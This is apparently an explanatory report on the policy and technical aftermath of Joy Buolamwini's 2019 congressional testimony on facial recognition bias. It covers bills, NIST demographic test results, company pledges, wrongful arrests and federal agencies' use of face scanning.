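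The Register's *Before we lose our minds over sentient AI, what about self-driving cars* called the questions about sentient machines "a bit bizarre" and took its headline from Buolamwini's reply. Research associations paid more attention to funding. Anderson (2019), in *House Science Committee Explores the Ethical and Social Implications of AI*, wrote for the Computing Research Association that the committee broadly agreed on the need for more interdisciplinary work and more resources for researchers. COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications* reported that several speakers had called for more social science research. Neither association's account mentioned the accountability tax or legal protection for auditors.

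### What became law

The Science Committee continued to work on its AI strategy. Witnesses at another hearing in September urged the committee to address ethics and bias, according to Nextgov's *Experts Urge Congress to Consider Implications of AI Bias and Human-Robot Interactions* (2019). In March 2020, Johnson introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act with Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican. Congress included it in the annual defence bill, which became law on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto.

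The act set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. NIST also had to develop best practices for documenting datasets, including which populations they include and exclude. Buolamwini had called something very close to this the least Congress should do, but she wanted such records to be compulsory, and the act only told NIST to publish guidance. The idea may not have come from her, because Clark had also proposed labels for datasets at the hearing and Whittaker had described a similar scheme.

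The act also created an advisory subcommittee on AI in law enforcement. One of its tasks was to consider whether government use of facial recognition needed more oversight and limits. The subcommittee could advise the president but had no authority over police departments.

Congress returned to testing in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which directed NIST to support research on measuring and improving biometric identification, including facial recognition. Some of the NIST provisions began in a bill that Stevens had sponsored. The law also ordered a study of how such systems affect historically marginalised communities. Buolamwini had gone further, asking for intersectional audits to be compulsory for companies that sell AI to public agencies.

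### The bills that did not pass

The Oversight Committee's bipartisan agreement never became law. Cummings died in October 2019, and Carolyn Maloney succeeded him. She opened a third hearing on January 15, 2020, by calling facial recognition "not ready for primetime", according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. Maloney and Jordan both said they wanted a bipartisan bill, according to a memo by Monument Advocacy (2020), a lobbying firm.

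Individual members introduced many bills of their own. These are the ones closest to Buolamwini's concerns, none of which has become law:

| Bill | Main sponsors | First introduced | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Ron Wyden, Cory Booker, Yvette Clarke | April 2019 | Companies must assess the effects of their automated decision systems |
| No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act | Yvette Clarke, Ayanna Pressley, Rashida Tlaib | July 2019 | No facial recognition in most federally funded public housing |
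| Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act | Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley, Pramila Jayapal, Ayanna Pressley | June 2020 | No federal use until Congress authorises it |
| Traveler Privacy Protection Act | Jeff Merkley, John Kennedy | November 2023 | Limits on facial recognition at airport security |
| ICE Out of Our Faces Act | Ed Markey, Pramila Jayapal | February 2026 | No facial recognition by immigration agencies |

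The Algorithmic Accountability Act, the bill to which Buolamwini had suggested adding her tax, was broader than she told McNerney. It covered companies that met either its revenue threshold or its threshold for consumers and devices, not only those that met both, so the tax would have applied to more companies than she implied. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. From 2022 it focused on important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing and credit, and would have required companies to check how well their systems worked for different groups, including groups defined by combinations of traits. Private employers, which most of Buolamwini's own remedies did not reach, would therefore have had to carry out something like an intersectional audit. The three versions before 2025 died in committee.

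The Moratorium Act came closest to her May request. It would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress passed a law that permitted particular uses and set rules for them, including standards for accuracy by gender, skin colour and age. States and cities without a similar moratorium would have lost some federal police grants. Pressley represented the Massachusetts district where the Algorithmic Justice League was based and had questioned Buolamwini in May, but these links do not show that the testimony shaped the bill. The sponsors introduced it a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, when Congress was debating police powers more widely. They reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but neither version got a committee vote.

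Bills that set narrower limits got further. The George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which would have restricted facial recognition on federal officers' body and car cameras, passed the House in 2020 and 2021 but not the Senate. A bill on facial recognition at airports had Republican support from the start. Its 2025 version would generally have required security officers to get passengers' consent before scanning their faces. The Senate Commerce Committee planned to vote on it that July, but took it off the agenda after travel companies objected.

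None of these bills included an AI accountability tax, and Congress did not change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to protect auditors. Court rulings, however, reduced auditors' legal risk under the act. In March 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled that researchers would not violate it by creating fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, even if the sites' terms of use forbade it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the act more narrowly, though it did not rule on audits.

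## Companies, government agencies and test results since 2019

Buolamwini's audits had measured gender classification, and in mid-2019 NIST was preparing a far larger test of facial recognition. After the Oversight Committee's hearing on June 4, NIST said in its written answers, *Questions for Charles H. Romine*, that it would report results for combined groups, as Buolamwini had asked in May. It would not measure skin tone, which is hard to estimate from ordinary government photographs. Microsoft had submitted algorithms to NIST's testing programme, but Amazon had not.

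### NIST's 2019 study

NIST published the results that December. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots, visa and immigration application portraits, and pictures taken at border crossings.

The tests measured two kinds of error. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person. After a false non-match on a phone, the owner can usually try again. A false match in a police or immigration search can lead to an accusation, detention or deportation.

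False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the application portraits, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates. Women generally had two to five times as many false matches as men.

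Black people had the lowest false non-match rate of any group in the mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates in the lower-quality border photographs.

The study partly supports Buolamwini's argument that facial recognition was likely to share the biases of gender classification. Women and people of African descent had higher rates of the error that matters most in a police search. But her audits could not have predicted the high rates for East Asians and American Indians, and NIST did not examine whether skin tone caused the errors. Grother and colleagues also complained that people had "widely cited" the gender classification audits as evidence against facial recognition.

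### The industry's reading, and the reply

Some developers, including Idemia and NEC, had submitted identification algorithms with no detectable gap in false matches. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, concluded that facial recognition performed "far more effectively" across demographic groups than the press had reported. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by Reason, went further, saying recent improvements "seriously undercut the narrative" of bias. It cited Customs and Border Protection, which had used travellers' citizenship as a stand-in for race and found a "negligible" effect on its face matches.

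The critics had a point about the best algorithms, but Buolamwini also had reasons other than unequal errors for wanting a moratorium. CBP's result is less reassuring for police searches, because travellers face a camera in good light and the software can often compare them with only the passengers on one flight.

Absolute error rates can also mislead. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* acknowledges that false match rates are often more than 100 times worse for one group than another, but adds that absolute differences are often below 1% and that many algorithms are 98–99% accurate for every group. That accuracy figure counts missed matches, the error for which NIST had found small gaps anyway. A low false match rate, meanwhile, can still cause many errors when software searches a large database. In Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*,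 a set of slides from a June talk, the NIST scientist gives an approximation that works for many algorithms when the result is small:

chance of a false match in a search ≈ people in the database × false match rate per comparison

In his example, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. Comparisons within the smaller group produce a false match once in 100,000 times, comparisons within the larger group do so once in 10 million, and the software never matches a person from one group to someone in the other. Although both error rates are low, searching for 1,000 people from each group, none of them in the database, would produce about 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger.

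Critics also object to the photographs used in the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that a buyer can learn little from clear, static benchmark images about how a system will perform on surveillance footage. NIST's 2019 study used no surveillance video and no pictures from the internet.

These figures are hard to apply to police searches because investigators often set no threshold and have the software return a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for a person to review. If the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, whatever the suspect's race. The outcome then depends on the reviewer, whom NIST did not test.

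### Have the gaps closed?

Facial recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, but error rates still differ between demographic groups. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, published in 2026, error rates in NIST's verification test fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. Yet in NIST's data from March 2025, the ten best systems still had, on average, about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. The best system falsely matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

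Some of these ratios may be too high. Small groups give noisy estimates, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name can make a correct match look false. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading vendor, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice he sees racial gaps of about 1.5 times. He has a commercial interest in that figure, and it came from a private conversation rather than a published test.

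NIST also tests searches of a database of about 350,000 people. In examples from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, false matches were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as common for West African women. Unequal group sizes distort both figures, because the database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches come mostly from a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, groups of equal size would have given gaps of roughly 60 times for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women. With a better algorithm in the same examples, the gap was no more than 3 times.

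These differences can also be large in absolute terms. Grother's 2026 slides include an algorithm that falsely matched one in 16 East Asian women. At the same threshold, it gave one false match in 500 searches for Eastern European women. He advised buyers to avoid algorithms whose false match rates vary between groups.

The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One had narrowed their gaps by region of birth, sex and age, SenseTime's had widened, and the other four had mixed records. Companies can evidently reduce these gaps, but improving overall accuracy does not automatically do so.

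Buolamwini had blamed skewed datasets for much of the problem. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* partly supports this, saying that false matches can occur when training data includes too few people from a group, even if every photograph is excellent. But the Federation of American Scientists cites experiments in which balanced training data did not produce equal accuracy, so collecting more faces may not be enough.

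There is much less recent evidence on gender classification, the task she audited. NIST published a report on it in 2015, but its current tests of facial analysis cover other tasks, such as estimating age. Demographic gaps in age estimation are narrowing among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (May 2026). Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, tested gender classification by commercial and open-source systems on photographs of athletes from eight countries. Among people from the Global South, accuracy for men and women differed by as much as 38.5 percentage points. Their benchmark used different faces from Buolamwini's and included deliberately altered images, so the figure does not show whether any one product has improved since 2018.

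### What the companies promised

In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, three companies that Buolamwini had audited announced limits on facial recognition within four days:

| Company | Date | Promise | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | June 8 | Stop offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | No end date |
| Amazon | June 10 | No police use of its facial recognition | After one year |
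| Microsoft | June 11 | No sales of facial recognition to US police departments | Once a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it |

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made the company's promise in a 2020 letter to members of Congress. He also wrote that IBM opposed the use of any company's facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. But in 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric matching system for Britain's Home Office, for use by police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with the letter because the system was not general-purpose and did not carry out mass surveillance. IBM may have kept to its wording, but few readers of the letter would have expected the company to help police match faces.

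Amazon said a year might give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice. The pause had always exempted groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims. In January 2024, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images and video. Amazon denied breaking its promise, which it now said covered face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. The disclosure did not show the FBI using Rekognition to identify faces, but Amazon's later description is narrower than "police use" and allows more use by other agencies.

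Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, tied the company's promise to legislation, which made it the closest of the three to the moratorium Buolamwini had requested in May 2019. The promise did not mention federal agencies. Congress has not passed the law Smith described. Microsoft later changed its facial recognition terms to ban use by or for American police departments.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced it would withdraw the features of its face software that guessed gender, age and emotion. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until June 30, 2023. The product had done well in Buolamwini's retest, but Microsoft said such features could be used to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. The decision supports her view that better accuracy does not settle whether a company should sell a tool.

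HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2019. HireVue said its own research showed that visual analysis added little to what it could learn from candidates' words, which it continued to analyse. The company had judged faces for years before reaching that conclusion, which is a good argument for testing such products before employers use them. Buolamwini had called for outside testing of AI in employment in June 2019.

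The companies' promises weaken Buolamwini's case against self-regulation a little, because the companies gave up some business without a law requiring it. Her audits may have helped prompt the promises, but the timing points more strongly to the protests. The promises did not bind other vendors, and the Federation of American Scientists names Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs taken from the internet, as one of the suppliers American police use most.

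### Wrongful arrests

In May 2019, Buolamwini had to use a case from Sri Lanka to show the harm a false match could do. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had already arrested Nijeer Parks that February after a false match, but the public did not learn of it until December 2020. The delay supports her complaint that police did not report how their systems performed.

By March 2026, facial recognition had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, most of them of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft based on a dim surveillance image. They later held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. A white grandmother from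 Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home.

Police mistakes contributed to many of these arrests. In Gatlin's case, officers searched with a grainy picture of a partly hidden face and then steered the victim towards identifying him. Defenders of the technology say that requiring officers to confirm a match would prevent most such harm. But software tends to fail on faces that people also find hard to tell apart, so a witness who sees a lookalike in a photo line-up can easily make the same mistake. New York police treat a match only as a lead and have a specialist unit review it. They still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described.

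The nine known errors nationwide are a minimum, and the national error rate remains unknown. The count is small compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York police alone made with the help of facial recognition in the first five years they used it. The cases strongly support Buolamwini's argument about oversight. They are weaker evidence that errors fall unequally on different groups, because nine cases are too few to separate the software's biases from police decisions about whom to search for and arrest.

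Better evidence of unequal harm comes from Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. The FTC found higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and in 2023 it banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Buolamwini's proposed moratorium covered only the police, so it would not have stopped Rite Aid.

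Some states and cities have since set their own rules. Montana and Utah require police to get a warrant for facial recognition searches. Maryland limits searches to certain serious crimes and requires police to tell defence lawyers about the searches. Detroit police, who settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, must find other evidence before they put someone identified by software in a line-up.

### Federal agencies and Buolamwini's campaigns

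In 2020, Buolamwini began to argue for a permanent regulator. *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild*, which she published with Erik Learned-Miller, Vicente Ordóñez and Jamie Morgenstern, called for a federal office modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines and medical devices. The office would sort uses of facial recognition by risk and require evidence that a product was suitable for its intended use. The proposal addressed part of what her May 2019 request had left open. Congress has not created the office. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, was still stressing the lack of a federal framework for the technology, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

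In early 2022, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) planned to make taxpayers verify their faces through the company ID.me before they could use online accounts. Buolamwini urged the agency to stop in an article for The Atlantic, and her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, ran a campaign called DropID.me. After objections from both parties in Congress, the IRS dropped the requirement and let people verify themselves in a live video interview instead. The case fits her idea of exclusion overhead, since people the software rejected could wait hours to speak to someone.

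The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares travellers' faces with their identity documents at airport checkpoints, and it has planned to extend the system to more than 400 airports. Travellers may refuse and ask an officer to check their documents. The Algorithmic Justice League's Freedom Flyers campaign encourages them to refuse, and the league's 2025 report, *Comply to Fly?*, argued that TSA often failed to make the choice clear. Buolamwini's objection here is mainly about consent, so making the scanner more accurate would not resolve it.

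Since December 26, 2025, a federal regulation has allowed CBP to photograph all non-citizens when they enter or leave the country. The government can keep those pictures for 75 years. American citizens may decline the scan, and CBP deletes their photographs within 12 hours.

Officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and CBP now also scan faces in the street with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, describe its use during an operation in Minnesota that, by the city of Minneapolis's estimate, led to about 4,000 arrests. They argue that the technology extends immigration enforcement to citizens as well as immigrants. According to an internal document published by 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps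 the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees both agencies, issued a directive in 2023 that let citizens opt out of face scans outside law enforcement and barred officers from acting on a match alone. In 2026, Wired reported that the department had quietly removed department-wide limits on facial recognition before approving the app.

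NEC supplies the app, according to the department's list of its AI systems. An NEC algorithm was among those with no detectable gap in false matches in NIST's 2019 study, but that result came from posed photographs, and the app may use a different version. Even if the app worked equally well on everyone, officers could still use it to identify people who had not agreed to a scan, so Buolamwini's May 2019 warning about abuse would still apply.
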